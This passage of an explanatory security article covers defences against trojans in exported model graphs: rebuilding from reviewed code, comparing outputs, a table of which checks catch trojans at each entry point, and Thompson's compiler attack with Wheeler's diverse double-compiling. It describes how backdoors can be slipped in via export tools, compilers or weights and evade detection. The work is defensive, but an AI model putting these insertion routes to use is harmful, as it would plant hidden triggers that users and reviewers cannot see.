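The local copy matters because a repository can change while someone is using it. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, a library for image and video generators. The library checked a repository in one request and downloaded it in another, so an attacker could change the contents in between. The maintainers fixed this in May 2026.

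In the toy example, the reviewed code expects two tensors, the matrix and c. If the third party's safetensors file also contains s, the comparison in step 3 reveals it. If s is instead a constant in the uploaded graph, the safetensors file looks normal, but the rebuilt filter doesn't include s because it doesn't use that graph. Either way, a message with the trigger gets the scores (3, 6) from the uploaded filter and (3, 1) from the rebuilt one.

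The output comparison in step 4 checks that the user rebuilt the model correctly. With the wrong activation function, for instance, every tensor would load without an error, but the answers would be wrong on most inputs. Matching outputs don't rule out a trojan in the uploaded graph, because the test inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger. The user doesn't have to settle whether there is one, because they aren't going to run that graph. Still, if the two models agreed on 999 inputs and differed sharply on one, that input would be worth a closer look.

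#### What the rebuild removes and what it leaves

The procedure removes three places where a trojan could have entered: the third party's export tool, the upload to the hub, and any repackaging along the way. This works even if no scanner or reviewer could find the trojan.

Three other risks remain. The reviewer may have missed a trojan in the source code, the weights may contain a backdoor, and the compiler or runtime on the user's machine can still alter the graph. The user's export tool also needs some care, so it helps if the second person in step 2 uses a copy from an independent source.

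The procedure also needs suitable weights. If the third party supplies only an optimised or quantized ONNX file, its tensors may no longer correspond to those in the model code, and the user will have to ask for the original weights. If the model has a custom architecture, there is no reviewed code to start from, so the user has to review the uploader's code before rebuilding the model. Judging by Siddiq and colleagues' count of custom code, most users won't face this second problem.

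Not every user has to repeat the work. For quantized files, Liu and Tsai suggest that the producer sign a list of all inputs and that independent rebuilders publish signed reports of whether they got the same file. They also suggest keeping these reports in a public log so that nobody can quietly remove one. The same arrangement would suit exported graphs, which take fewer resources to rebuild. A user would then only need to look up the reports and trust that at least some rebuilders were honest.

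### What each measure detects

A malicious author can put a valid signature on a model that contains a trojan. The attestation can correctly identify the commit that contains the trojan term T(x)s, and every honest rebuilder will get a graph with the same extra nodes. Matching rebuilds would show that nobody added the trojan after that commit.

These measures still make an attack riskier. The attacker has to leave the trojan in source code that other people can read, with their name on it, instead of adding it to one exported file. If someone finds the trojan later, the records help trace every model built from the commit that introduced it.

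The table adds the weights and the stages of distribution to the entry points that Childress and colleagues list.

| Where the trojan or backdoor enters | Hash | Signature | Provenance attestation | Rebuild from reviewed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub or mirror alters the file after release | Detects it, if the hash came from elsewhere | Detects it | Detects it | Avoids it |
| Attacker uploads with a stolen hub password | Shows only that the file is new | Detects it, if the signing key is safe | Detects it, if the user insists on one | Avoids it |
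| Third party repackages the model | Shows that the file differs | Identifies who signed the new version | Gives the stated inputs and process | Avoids it |
| Publisher's export tool | No | No | May name the tool | Avoids it, if the user's tool is clean |
| Architecture search | No | No | May name the search program | No, unless the reviewer finds it in the resulting code |
| Source code | No | No | Names the commit | No, unless the reviewer finds it |
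| Weights | No | No | May name the data and training code | No |
| Compiler on the user's machine | No | No | No | No |

Rerunning the search or the training with clean tools could help with two of these rows, with the drawbacks already described. The case in the bottom row is the hardest, because the user may still run a trojan even when the code, weights and graph are all clean.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

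Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He explained how to exploit the fact that a compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled.

He altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password to the compiled program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but each new compiler still inherited the alterations from the previous one.

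The same trick could produce a structural trojan. Suppose a compiler recognises a popular export tool and makes it add T(x)s to every graph. The source code of the model, the export tool and the compiler is all clean. Everyone who rebuilds the graph using that compiler gets the same trojaned graph, so comparing the rebuilds doesn't reveal the trojan.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He called the method diverse double-compiling. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second, unrelated compiler, and it has two steps:

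1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source code prescribes, although its bytes will differ from the suspect compiler's, because the two compilers translate code differently.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again, and compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler is unaltered, it and the compiler from step 1 were built from the same source code. They should compile that code in the same way, so the result of step 2 should be identical to the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the result of step 2 won't have them, and the files will differ.

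This works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, so it depends on reproducible builds. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trojan. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a compatible way, and the user can pick the second one without telling anybody. Wheeler first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler and later on the widely used GCC.

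For a model's graph, a simpler version is often enough, because an export tool doesn't normally have to process itself. The user can build the export tool with two unrelated compilers and export the same model with both copies. The graphs should be identical. If one compiler adds T(x)s, the comparison will show the extra nodes.

Wheeler's method shows that a compiler matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. It could expose a model compiler like ImpNet if the malicious part were missing from the published source. It wouldn't detect Chen and colleagues' attack, because their compiler is unmodified and does what its source code specifies.
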